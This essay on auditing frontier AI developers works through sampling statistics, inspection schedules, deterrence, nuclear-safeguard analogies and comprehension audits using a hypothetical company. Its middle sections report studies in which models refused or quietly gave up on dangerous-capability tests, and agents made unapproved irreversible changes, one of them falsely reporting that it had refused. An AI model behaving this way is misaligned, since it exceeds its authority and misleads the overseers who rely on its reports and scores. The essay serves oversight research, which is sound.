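They also prove that to rule out *m* missed items among *N* that the search passed over, any valid method has to inspect a number roughly proportional to *N*/*m*, even if the auditor chooses each item based on what she has already found. This soon becomes impractical for long lists. Suppose Corvane's monitoring program raises alerts on 500 of its 200,000 transcripts. To show that it missed fewer than 20 that deserved an alert, the auditor would have to read about 28,000 of the remaining transcripts without finding one that did, which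 would take her 1,400 days. Another AI system could read them for her, but she would then need to know how often that system misses transcripts that deserve an alert.

### When to inspect

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture, release gates and security practices change slowly, so a thorough assessment once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, releases and incidents are separate events, and each can trigger a review of whether safeguards were in place and decisions were appropriate. Model behaviour and system settings can change at any moment, so claims about them need automated monitoring that records changes and sends an alert when something moves outside agreed limits. The schedule should also depend on how much risk a change carries.

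At Corvane, this would mean examining each approval soon after it happens, while people still remember the reasons for it. Software could check every transcript for a completed scan. The auditor could draw about 7 recipe changes each week instead of 90 at the end of the quarter. If a team stopped reviewing one in four of its changes, a sample of 7 of that team's changes would have an 87 percent chance of including an unreviewed one. The weekly draw would be split among three teams, so she would usually need longer to find the problem, but she could still learn of it weeks before a quarterly audit began.

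An audit's conclusions can also be set to expire under certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues describe "live certification", in which each certificate names the model version, safety settings and type of release it depends on, and an important change to any of these automatically flags or downgrades the certificate. There is no consensus yet on which changes are important, and a developer that updates its models every week could have a certificate permanently under review. Benbouzid and colleagues have the auditor define the criteria for the next audit when reporting on the current one. This at least settles which changes are important before the developer has a particular change to defend.

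Predictable inspections give people time to prepare, which matters most when the evidence is what people know. Bodkin and colleagues notify contributors only after the auditors have finished preparing, then hold the meeting soon enough that nobody can make up for poor understanding by studying. If the meeting isn't held within the time allowed, the auditors record the result as "unable to assess", and the contribution faces the same restrictions as a failed one until the meeting takes place. Without that rule, a team that expected to fail would have a reason to keep postponing.

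A fixed rotation is predictable too. Suppose the auditor could visit only one of Corvane's three teams each quarter. If she visited them in turn, she would reach all of them within nine months, but after each visit a team would know it was safe for the next two quarters. If she chose at random every quarter, no team could rule out a visit, but any given team would have a 20 percent chance of going a whole year without one. A sensible compromise is to guarantee each team one visit a year on an unpredictable date and add some random repeat visits.

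### When the developer adapts to the audit

So far, the calculations have treated defects as accidents. But people may skip a step on purpose, because it is slow and they don't expect anyone to notice. In the simplest model, an audit deters them if

inspection probability × sensitivity × penalty > gain from skipping the step

Sensitivity is the chance that an auditor recognises a defect when she examines an item that has one. Suppose skipping one review saves Corvane $1,500 in staff time and the auditor's sensitivity is 80 percent. She examines 30 of the pre-training team's 660 unflagged changes, or 4.5 percent, so a skipped review has a 3.6 percent chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed $41,250 to deter it. In the data team, where she examines 30 of 120 changes, a penalty above $7,500 is enough. Examining 30 changes gives her almost the same information about each team's defect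 rate, but it deters a single skipped review much less in the larger team.

False alarms make the condition harder to meet, because a team that did its reviews might also have to pay the penalty. If the auditor detects 80 percent of the defective changes she examines but wrongly reports a defect in 10 percent of the good ones, the team's incentive to do its reviews depends on the difference of 70 percentage points, and the penalty for the pre-training team has to exceed about $47,000.

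The penalty has to grow with the number of defects, because a flat penalty that deters one skipped review may not deter many. Suppose Corvane pays a flat $50,000 if the auditor finds any unreviewed changes by the pre-training team, however many there are, and never pays for a false alarm. Skipping one review isn't worth it, because it saves $1,500 but carries an expected penalty of about $1,800. Skipping 66 reviews saves $99,000. The auditor will catch at least one of them about 92 percent of the time, so the expected penalty is about $46,000, which is $53,000 less than the team saves.

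Bodkin and colleagues propose penalties that increase with repeated or more serious failures. A failed audit pauses the release of any system that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, a unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. For a frontier developer, even a short delay to a major release could easily cost more than doing all the reviews its staff might skip.

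The penalties fall on the organization, and Bodkin and colleagues don't want a failure to affect anyone's performance review, for the good reason that people who fear for their jobs are less likely to admit what they don't know. But an engineer who skips a review to get home on time then saves her own time while the company bears the risk of a penalty, so the condition above holds for the company but not for her. Corvane's managers would have to give her other reasons to do the review. Feeling accountable may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

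The model also assumes that people know the inspection probability but not which items the auditor will choose. If Corvane's engineers learn her keywords, they can describe a change to a safety filter without using them. In the pre-training team, this lowers the change's chance of inspection from 100 percent to less than 5 percent. She can keep the keywords secret and change them regularly, but the random draws keep the probability above zero even if engineers learn them.

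### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed practice of sampling when the inspected party may be cheating. Its inspectors verify that countries haven't diverted nuclear material from declared uses to weapons. A plant's operator declares what is in every container, and the inspectors measure the contents of some containers.

The IAEA doesn't start from a tolerable defect rate. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it measures performance by the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. This is roughly the amount someone would need for a bomb, and for plutonium it is 8 kilograms. The usual form of the sample-size formula is

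n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of items that would have to be defective to make up the significant quantity, and β is the accepted risk of missing them all. For example, suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A thief would have to empty 4 of them to get 8 kilograms, so with a 5 percent risk of missing the theft, an inspector should check 106.

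The formula approximates the exact calculation for short lists, which gives 105 containers for this store. Krieger and Burr find that the exact calculation saves at most three items in cases relevant to the IAEA's work, but they think this saving is worthwhile when each measurement is expensive.

A careful thief might instead take half a kilogram from each of 16 containers. More containers would then be defective, so the inspector would need to check only 35, but she would need an instrument precise enough to detect that a quarter of the contents was missing. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann describe in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* how to plan for both strategies, with quick measurements on many items and increasingly sensitive ones on smaller samples. Sanborn (1981) points out in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* that, under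 the IAEA's approach to such measurements, the chance of detection depends only on the total amount falsified, so the thief gains nothing by spreading the theft differently.

AI auditors could combine quick and careful checks in the same way. Corvane's auditor could use software to check all 1,200 recipe changes for missing signatures, skim a few hundred for reviews that took under a minute, and study a few dozen closely enough to tell whether the reviewer understood the change.

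The idea of a significant quantity is harder to transfer. It works best for computing power, since large training runs need a lot of it. If an unauthorised project at Corvane needed 10,000 chip-hours and had to hide them among 1,000 ordinary jobs averaging 500 chip-hours each, it would take up 20 jobs, and the formula gives a sample of 140. Skipped safety reviews may have no such minimum. If one skipped review is enough to cause serious harm, *D* is 1 and the auditor must examine nearly the whole list.

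The IAEA also makes some of its inspections unpredictable. At certain fuel plants, the operator regularly declares what it has received, produced and shipped, before it knows whether inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates and compare the material with the declarations, which the operator can no longer change. An AI developer could do something similar by sending its auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's approvals and code reviews. Staff could not then backdate a record after learning that the auditor had selected it.

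## Examining a selected item

The auditor of Corvane, a hypothetical AI developer, examines all 40 of the quarter's stage-gate approvals. Approval 17 permitted the release of an updated model to customers. The gate requires four tests, including a set of 100 cyberattack tasks. If the model solves more than 20 of them, Corvane can't release it. The named approver has to sign after all four tests have finished.

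### From the record to the model

Corvane's staff offer her a PDF of the approval, but she opens the original in the approval system herself. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, evidence is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly and when it is an original rather than a copy. Electronic records are also more reliable when the company has effective controls over them, so she asks who can edit an approval after the signature and whether the system logs the edit. The approval date is weak evidence if an administrator can change it without leaving a trace.

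An outside firm ran one of the four tests, and Corvane forwarded the firm's report to the auditor. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) covers electronic information that reaches an auditor through the company. She has to learn where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company modified it or whether the controls over its handling work. The easiest test is to ask the outside firm for its own copy of the report and compare it with the one Corvane sent.

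Next she checks the order of events, using computer-recorded times rather than dates someone typed into a form. The last test result arrived at 11:05 on 14 May, the approver signed at 16:20, and the release followed the next morning, so approval 17 would pass if she stopped here.

She then checks which version of the model was tested. Each test log includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters the model. Gomez and colleagues suggest using this kind of cryptographic check to compare the version a company evaluated with the version it deployed. The fingerprints match for three of the tests. The fourth, the cyber test, ran on a version from 6 May, before a final round of training. She also compares the filters, tools and instructions, because the same model can behave differently with a different setup.

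The approval file contains only the results that somebody added, so she checks it against the list of jobs on Corvane's computers to look for missing test runs. She finds one. On 13 May, staff started the cyber test on the final version, then cancelled it after 40 tasks because another team needed the machines. The final version had solved 9 of those tasks, compared with 4 for the earlier version. That difference could be luck, but the approver should have seen it. Gomez and colleagues also propose that auditors read committee minutes to find deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.

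These checks fit into the quarter of a day she allowed for each approval. Reading transcripts, rerunning tests and interviewing people take longer, so she does them only for the approvals that worry her, using her reserve days.

### Reading what the model did in a test

The 6 May version solved only 10 of the 100 cyber tasks. The auditor should read some of the 90 failed attempts before accepting this as a sign of limited ability, because a model can also fail if it refuses to try or its tools don't work.

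The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, looked for such problems in 6,390 transcripts from its own cyber tests. Nine models had each attempted 71 tasks ten times, and many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. Researchers first read a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks and noted anything odd. They next measured features of all the transcripts, such as the number of messages and how often each model used its tools. They then used keywords and a second language model to search for specific problems. The second model read one message at a time and checked it for problems such as refusals.

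The length of the transcripts revealed the worst problem. About 30 percent of the transcripts from a model the Institute calls B4 were around 800 messages long, and 95 percent of B4's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers. It did not engage with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts, so the Institute couldn't tell whether it could solve those tasks.

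Other models made a first attempt, then gave up less openly by declaring the task impossible, asking for help or writing instructions for the user to follow. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75 percent of their messages, although the setup required a call in nearly every message. The Institute doesn't know how much fixing these problems would have raised the scores.

Faults of this kind are dangerous at a release gate because they lower the score, and a low score allows the release. A model that refuses during a test might still help a customer who words the request differently.

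The Institute recommends checking results by more than one method. In its own data, a keyword search found a standard refusal in 10 percent of the transcripts from another model, B5, and a usage-policy warning in 31 percent, while the language-model scans found almost nothing wrong with B5. Both results can be correct, because the scans covered only some of the tasks and measured the share of messages, not transcripts, with a problem. But anyone who relied on the scans alone would have thought B5's results were clean.

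Each scan of 90 transcripts cost about £30. At that price, checking all 200,000 of Corvane's transcripts for one problem would cost about £67,000, though shorter transcripts would cost less. The Institute only spot-checked the scanner's answers, and it acknowledges that its manual review had no sampling procedure that could put an upper bound on how common a problem was. Corvane's auditor can easily add one by reading 30 of the 90 failed attempts, chosen at random. If the model made a real effort in all 30, she can be 95 percent confident that at most 7 of the 90 lacked a real effort.

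### Running the test again

The auditor can repeat part of Corvane's work with little computing by regrading the saved answers. If a program did the original grading, she should get exactly the same score. Running the model again takes more computing and may give a different result, because a model's output is usually partly random.

Rerunning each task once is reasonably informative about an average. The auditor runs the released version on all 100 cyber tasks and it solves 13, which is under the limit. One run is much less informative about a behaviour that matters by itself, such as an agent bypassing a required approval. If the agent does this in one run out of eight, a single run has an 87.5 percent chance of missing it. If Corvane tested this once and found no problem, an auditor who repeats the test once will probably find none either, and both may wrongly take this as confirmation.

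The zero-defect rule gives the number of runs the auditor needs. If a failure happens in one run out of eight on average, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (7/8)ⁿ. With eight runs, she would miss it 34 percent of the time. She needs 23 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and 35 for a 99 percent chance.

Evidence from August 2026 suggests that failures like this are common in AI agents. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT databases, for a total of 2,128 runs. The main tests repeated each task 8, 16 or 32 times, depending on the task and model. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task.

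One task closely resembles a stage gate. The agent was asked to reopen an incident, which was allowed, and to advance a change to a system, which required a board's approval that nobody had given. It should have reopened the incident and stopped before advancing the change. At least one model from each of the six model families caused damage on this task. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 4 of 32 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did so in 5 of 32. An auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing Opus cause damage at least once.

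No combination of model and task produced damage in every run. Among the four models Khurdi used while designing the tasks, 13 combinations produced damage at least once, and a single run of one of these had, on average, an 80 percent chance of showing no damage. For three models he had held back, the figure was 57.5 percent, but only five combinations produced damage, fewer than the eight he had required in advance for a reliable estimate.

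The 80 percent figure doesn't indicate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work, because seven of the 13 combinations came from the smallest model and Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce damage some of the time. The figure may also be too low, because the calculation included a combination only if damage appeared within eight runs. A combination with a failure rate of one in eight would be left out about a third of the time, and leaving out combinations with rare failures makes single runs look more reliable than they are.

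Khurdi also found that a transcript can misrepresent what an agent did. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the unapproved change but wrote that it had refused. This was mostly confined to Llama, but anyone grading those transcripts would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The test environment's own success check was also unreliable on this task. The three held-back models caused damage in 20 runs, and the check passed 18 of them because it covered only the parts of the database that the task mentioned. Corvane's auditor should therefore check what changed in the system as well as read the agent's account.

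The auditor can't run every test 23 times, so she chooses the few where one failure would matter most. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the system and use the settings that customers will get. If she finds three failures in 23 runs and Corvane found none in its one run, she shouldn't assume that Corvane lied. A single run would usually have found nothing, so the flaw is in the test design, which required only one run.

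### What each kind of evidence is worth

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal controls, ranks four ways to test a control by how much evidence they ordinarily give. The table applies each one to approval 17, starting with the weakest.

| Method | At Corvane | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking the approver what she read before signing | Whether she remembers correctly and is being candid |
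| Observation | Attending a later gate meeting | What people do when no auditor is present |
| Inspection of documents | Comparing the approval, test logs and job list | Whether the approver read and understood the results |
| Re-performance | Regrading and rerunning the cyber test | Whether the approver judged the results sensibly |

According to the PCAOB, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Concluding that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works. At Corvane, the mismatched fingerprint is enough to show a defect, whatever the approver says.

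The auditor still interviews the approver, because the answers may explain what went wrong. The PCAOB recommends following one transaction through the whole process and asking staff at each important point what the procedure requires, including some questions about more than that transaction. Corvane's auditor asks which version the tests covered, what result would have led the approver to refuse, and what happens when a test can't finish before a launch. The approver says she assumed all four tests covered the final version. The approval form has no space for a version number, so she had no easy way to notice the mistake.

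The auditor records a critical defect because the released version had not completed the cyber test when the approver signed. Her own result of 13 out of 100 doesn't change the grade. She reports the missing space on the form separately as a design defect, since it could affect every approval.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Inquiry is much more useful for finding out whether the people responsible understand what they built. A log may show that an engineer had a file open for 40 minutes, but not what he learned from it. The comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose is a structured form of inquiry, with documents to check the answers against.

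The auditors need expert technical knowledge, and for a pilot, Bodkin and colleagues allow them about two weeks to learn the company's systems. They study the records of a contribution, looking especially for evidence of what people understood when they did the work. They may use AI to find and explain material, but they have to understand it well enough to lead the meeting themselves. Anyone who had a meaningful role in the contribution, or supervised it, can't audit it.

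The auditors then write an agenda and notify the team. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the history of the work. They can require anyone who had a material role to attend, and they can disregard anyone who had none. Bodkin and colleagues want the notice to be short but don't specify a number of days.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors can use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the contribution. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers back to check their understanding, and follow up on anything doubtful. They should make allowances for anxiety, disability and limited fluency in the language.

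Bodkin and colleagues require different depths of understanding for different parts of the work.

| Depth | What it applies to | What contributors have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process followed | Thorough knowledge, including the reasons for important decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge of the results and signs of careful thought about them |
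| Limited | The model's inner workings, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The standard in the last row applies to the team as a whole, so a team can meet it even if no one person fully understands the model. For each important aspect, at least one person has to be able to answer questions. If an expert has left, the people who build on that expert's work get a set period to learn it. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months reasonable for important systems.

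The auditors give one of three grades. A *pass* means the team showed acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined, although small gaps may remain. A *conditional pass* covers a failure in a noncritical part, or a gap left by someone's departure, and sets a deadline for fixing it. A *failure* means the team lacked a significant understanding of something important, or showed generally weak understanding of a central part of the work. The team can correct the draft report and appeal the result. An appeal should rely mainly on the original meeting, so that the team doesn't gain time to study.

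Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built a system that runs training experiments and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70 percent of the code. The team leader explains the design well, but when the auditor asks what happens to experiments that stop early, he says the system excludes them. The code instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished experiment could be chosen as the best. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails. Colleagues had reviewed every code change and the system had passed its automatic checks, but neither caught the problem, and a fixed list of general questions would probably have missed it too.

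In the second case, an engineer gets a strange result from a test, runs it again, gets a normal result and reports only the normal one. He can list three possible causes and explain why he didn't investigate further, but he can't justify discarding the first result. He passes, because Bodkin and colleagues treat this as a mistake in scientific judgment rather than a lack of understanding. They want to avoid giving people a reason to hide their mistakes.

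That pass seems generous, and other auditors might reasonably give a lower grade, since someone who understood the analysis would presumably know why a result could be discarded. A comprehension audit also can't replace an examination of records. If Corvane's rules required staff to report every test run, its auditor would count the discarded result as a defect however well the engineer explained it.

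### Objections to comprehension audits

One objection is that people could cram for the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the short notice leaves little time for it, that auditors can probe answers that sound rehearsed, and that a blameless process gives people less reason to cheat. But AI assistants can now explain unfamiliar code quickly, so even a few days' notice may be enough to cram for questions about a small contribution. Records from the time of the work are probably a better safeguard, because they give the auditor reason to doubt an engineer who explains a decision fluently but left no sign of having considered it at the time.

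Engineers could also be scapegoated for systems they couldn't realistically understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues make understanding a shared responsibility, limit it to what contributors can reasonably know, direct the consequences of a failure at the organisation, and prohibit retaliation. These protections are sensible, but managers receive the audit report and can often guess which of the four people in a 90-minute meeting couldn't answer. They could remember this even if they were banned from using the report in performance reviews.

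The questioning could also be superficial if the auditors lack expertise, access or time. Bodkin and colleagues rely on qualified auditors, deep access and short notice to prevent this. In their first case, the auditor found the problem only by understanding the system well enough to ask about an unusual situation and then insisting on seeing the code. Their safeguards therefore depend on finding auditors with that skill, who are scarce.

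No developer had piloted the method when Bodkin and colleagues wrote about it, and they call their grading criteria immature. They propose a pilot in which two auditors grade each meeting separately before comparing notes, with a target of at least 90 percent agreement. The pilot would measure cost and consistency. However, they acknowledge that if it found few gaps, it would not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting misunderstanding.

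## Estimating the defect rate and acting on it

Corvane's auditor has counted the defects in her sample, but her readers mostly want to know about the items she didn't examine.

### From a count to an upper bound

Suppose an auditor examines 59 random recipe changes and finds no defects. Her best single estimate of the defect rate is zero, but a process with a 3 percent defect rate would produce the same result about 17 percent of the time. She should therefore report an upper bound, the highest defect rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence.

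Clopper and Pearson published the standard method in 1934. The auditor considers higher and higher defect rates until a sample as good as hers would be too unlikely. If she found *k* defects among *n* items and wants confidence *C*, the bound *U* is the rate at which

P(k or fewer defects among n items) = 1 − C

If she found no defects, the left side is (1 − U)ⁿ, and solving for *U* gives

U = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

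The table gives the bounds at 95 percent confidence.

| Defects found | 17 items | 59 items | 93 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 32.6% | 10.3% | 6.6% |

Even if all 17 random comprehension audits in a quarter pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 16 percent.

The acceptance plans for a tolerable rate of 5 percent use the same calculation in reverse, so a sample passes if its bound is 5 percent or lower.

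In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) derive the zero-defect formula for software that detects AI-written text. They caution that the formula doesn't give the probability that the true rate is below the bound or predict that the next sample will be clean. The auditor must also fix the sample size before seeing any results, unless she uses a sequential test.

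Some auditors instead report a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent risk of error at each end. With no defects among 59 items, the upper end of that interval is 6.1 percent, so auditors should specify which kind of figure they are reporting.

The auditor doesn't need a bound for Corvane's approvals, because she examined all 40. If approval 17 was the only defective one, the rate was 2.5 percent.

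### Combining results from different groups

She examined all 60 recipe changes that her keyword search flagged and 30 from each team's remaining recipe changes. Suppose she found the following defects.

| Group | Changes | Examined | Defects found | Estimated defects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the search | 60 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Pre-training | 660 | 30 | 1 | 22 |
| Post-training | 360 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
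| Data | 120 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 1,200 | 150 | 13 | 52 |

She estimates the total number of defects by multiplying the defect rate in each group's sample by the size of the group, then adding the results. This gives 52 defects, or 4.3 percent of the list. Simply dividing the 13 defects she found by the 150 changes she examined would give 8.7 percent, which is too high because she examined all the flagged changes and a quarter of the data team's, but only one in 22 of the pre-training team's.

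She can do this only because she knows each change's chance of being sampled. Each pre-training change had a 1 in 22 chance, so each one she drew represents 22 changes. If she had examined only flagged changes, or ones she picked on a hunch, the rest would have had no chance of selection, and she could not have weighted her sample to represent them.

The estimate of 4.3 percent is also very uncertain. She can calculate an upper bound on each team's defect rate at 98.3 percent confidence, so that all three bounds hold together with about 95 percent confidence. The bounds are 18.5 percent for pre-training, 12.8 percent for post-training and 40.1 percent for data. With the six flagged defects, that allows up to 222 defective changes, or 18.5 percent of the list. This method is cautious, and a more refined one would give a lower figure, but much of the uncertainty would remain. Equal samples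 were a good way to check each team but a poor way to estimate the total, because 30 pre-training changes have to represent more than half of the list.

The choice of weights can also create or remove a finding. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests that showed signs of AI use with those that didn't. When they pooled all the pull requests, so that busy projects counted for more, people reviewed the AI-assisted ones less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. When they weighted by contributor instead, the gap disappeared. Both results can be correct, because the first describes the average pull request and the second the average contributor. An auditor should choose the weights before seeing the results, for the same reason she defines a defect beforehand.

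### When sampled items resemble each other

These bounds assume that the auditor drew changes individually. Suppose instead that Corvane had dozens of small teams and the auditor, to deal with fewer people, picked 6 teams at random and drew 10 changes from each. Changes from one team tend to be similar because the team has one manager and one set of habits, so she learns less from the tenth change than from the first.

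Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-team correlation, ρ. It is 0 if changes from the same team are no more alike than changes from different teams, and 1 if each team's changes are either all good or all defective. With *m* changes from each team, the auditor divides her sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2, this comes to 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so her 60 changes carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. If she found no defects, the upper bound rises from about 5 percent to about 13 percent. If ρ were 1, her sample would be equivalent to six independent changes, and the bound would be 39 percent.

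The conversion is approximate and conservative. An exact calculation for ρ = 0.2 gives a bound of about 12 percent if some teams have no defects and the rest share the same defect rate, and about 9 percent if the rates vary more smoothly from team to team. She can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because it has no defects to compare, so she must take it from earlier audits or assume a value.

If the sample does contain defects, she can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole teams from her data and recalculating the rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to 65,704 pairs from reviews of 82 scientific papers, redrawing whole papers 10,000 times. Treating the pairs as independent would have made the result look far more precise than it was.

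Redrawing groups works less well when defects are rare. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, simulated the method on programs from 56 programming problems. When the true defect rate was 3 percent, which is about as low as a good developer's should be, a nominal 95 percent confidence interval included it only about 80 percent of the time.

If the auditor wants to predict next quarter's defect rate, similarity among items can also matter when she draws them individually. Sixty changes that one AI agent wrote from the same instructions are closer to one piece of evidence about the agent than to sixty. Mandap and colleagues warn that shared authorship or prompts can invalidate the zero-defect bound.

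### Correcting for the inspector's mistakes

The calculations so far also assume that the inspector is always right. Dong's November 2026 preprint measured how often AI systems make mistakes when they audit code. A language model wrote solutions to short Python tasks. The study counted a solution as defective if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and as correct if it passed both. AI auditors then read 110 defective and 150 correct solutions without seeing the hidden tests.

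One reading by the main auditor caught 10.7 percent of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0 percent and falsely flagged 16.0 percent of the correct ones. Twenty readings, pooled from three auditors, caught 48.2 percent (95 percent interval: 36.7 to 60.0) and falsely flagged 36.0 percent of the correct ones (28.2 to 44.2). One of the three auditors gave almost the same verdict every time, so Dong suggests that the pool amounted to "nearer thirteen than twenty" readings.

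The auditors would probably catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes, since every defective program here had already passed the visible tests. Some of the misses may also not have been the auditors' fault, because two AI raters judged that for 44 of the 57 programs the pool missed, the task description didn't specify what the hidden tests required. That count of 44 should be treated with caution, since no human rated anything and an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. The catch and false-alarm rates are more reliable because a computer checked which programs failed the tests.

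Suppose an inspector with the pooled error rates reads Corvane's recipe changes and flags 40 percent of them. Some flags are correct and others are false alarms:

flag rate = defect rate × sensitivity + (1 − defect rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the defect rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

defect rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

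Here the formula gives a defect rate of (0.40 − 0.36) / (0.482 − 0.36), or about 33 percent. If the false-alarm rate is 28.2 percent, the low end of Dong's interval, the estimate rises to 59 percent. If it is 40 percent, the estimate is zero, and at 44.2 percent, the high end, the estimate is negative, which is impossible. The uncertainty about sensitivity is just as damaging. If sensitivity is 36.7 percent, the low end of its interval, and the false-alarm rate is 36 percent, the formula gives a defect rate of 571 percent.

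The correction fails because this inspector flags good and defective changes at similar rates. It flags 36.0 percent of good changes and 48.2 percent of defective ones, so the full range of possible defect rates, from 0 to 100 percent, corresponds to a range of only 12 percentage points in the flag rate. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate therefore changes the estimated defect rate by about eight points.

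*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the defect rate that includes uncertainty about the inspector as well as the sample. With a sample of 200 changes and an inspector tested on Dong's 110 defective and 150 correct programs, the 95 percent interval is roughly 33 percent plus or minus 74 percentage points. Even an unlimited number of changes would leave plus or minus 49 points. To narrow the interval further, the auditor would have to test the inspector more, mainly on good changes, because about three quarters of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

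According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the gap between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. An inspector that caught 80 percent of defects with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would have a gap of 70 points instead of 12, so the auditor would need only about a thirtieth as many items for the same precision.

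Impossible results also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to four results from a film catalogue and gets a rate below zero for three of them, because the false-alarm rate was estimated from three examples. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the formula can't recover any of them from a flag rate of zero.

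*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative estimates with zero. This does little harm in that paper, because its classifier caught 87 percent of true cases with 3 percent false alarms. With a poor inspector, however, a zero would look like a clean result, so the auditor should instead report that she couldn't estimate the rate.

She also can't assume that an inspector's error rates stay the same from one team's work to another's. In one of Fiedler's tests, an AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between its sensitivity and false-alarm rate was 38 points for one model and 9 for the other. Applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. If Corvane's auditor measured her inspector's error rates on the pre-training team's changes, she shouldn't use them to decide whether the data team does better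 or worse.

To measure an inspector's accuracy, the auditor can plant known defects among good items, or have experts re-examine a random selection of items without seeing the inspector's verdicts. The auditor should also check that the supposedly good items have no defects. In another of Dong's studies, the AI auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean results, and 8 of them did contain mistakes, which the study itself had introduced.

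An auditor that finds one defect in an item may miss others. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), two AI auditors checked records with two defects each. They reported exactly one of the two in 62 to 100 percent of tasks and both in no more than 33 percent. Missing the second defect hardly affects the share of defective items, but it can distort the severity grades. An inspector that stops after noticing a wrong document number will record a minor defect and may miss a critical one.

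For Corvane's recipe changes, much of this is avoidable. The auditor can check whether someone reviewed a change before its first use mostly by comparing names and times, and a careful person will rarely get it wrong. Judging the quality of the review is much harder. For that, the auditor could let an AI system suggest what to read, but she should estimate the rate from a random sample that people have examined.

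### Estimating what two inspectors both missed

If two inspectors examine the same items separately, the auditor can use their overlap to estimate how many defects they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second inspector found half of the first one's 12, so she probably finds about half of all defects. Her 10 would then be half of about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. In general,

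total defects = (first count × second count) / number shared

This formula gives no answer if the two reviewers found no defects in common. *Context Engineering* (2026) uses Chapman's version, which adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result. For the example above, it gives 19.4, with a margin of error of about 6 either way. Chapman's version always gives an answer, but the answer isn't always useful. In one case from the paper, one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 defects, and the formula gave a total of 12, which only repeats the second reviewer's count.

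The estimate works only if the inspectors' successes are independent and no defect is much harder to find than the others. Suppose 40 changes are defective, 16 obviously and 24 subtly, and each inspector finds three quarters of the obvious defects and none of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 12 defects, 9 of which the other also finds, so the estimate is 16. The auditor would conclude that the inspectors had found nearly all the defects, when they had missed more than half.

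Proving that errors are independent takes many cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a test of whether doctors and a language model make the same diagnostic mistakes. At the error rates in its example, a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3 percent of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60 percent of the time with 20,000.

A second preprint from November 2026, *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* by Momeu and Sen, shows how far the estimate can fall short. AI agents audited one software library 24 times, using two models and different instructions. They found 51 distinct defects that nobody had reported publicly, 15 of which appeared in only one audit.

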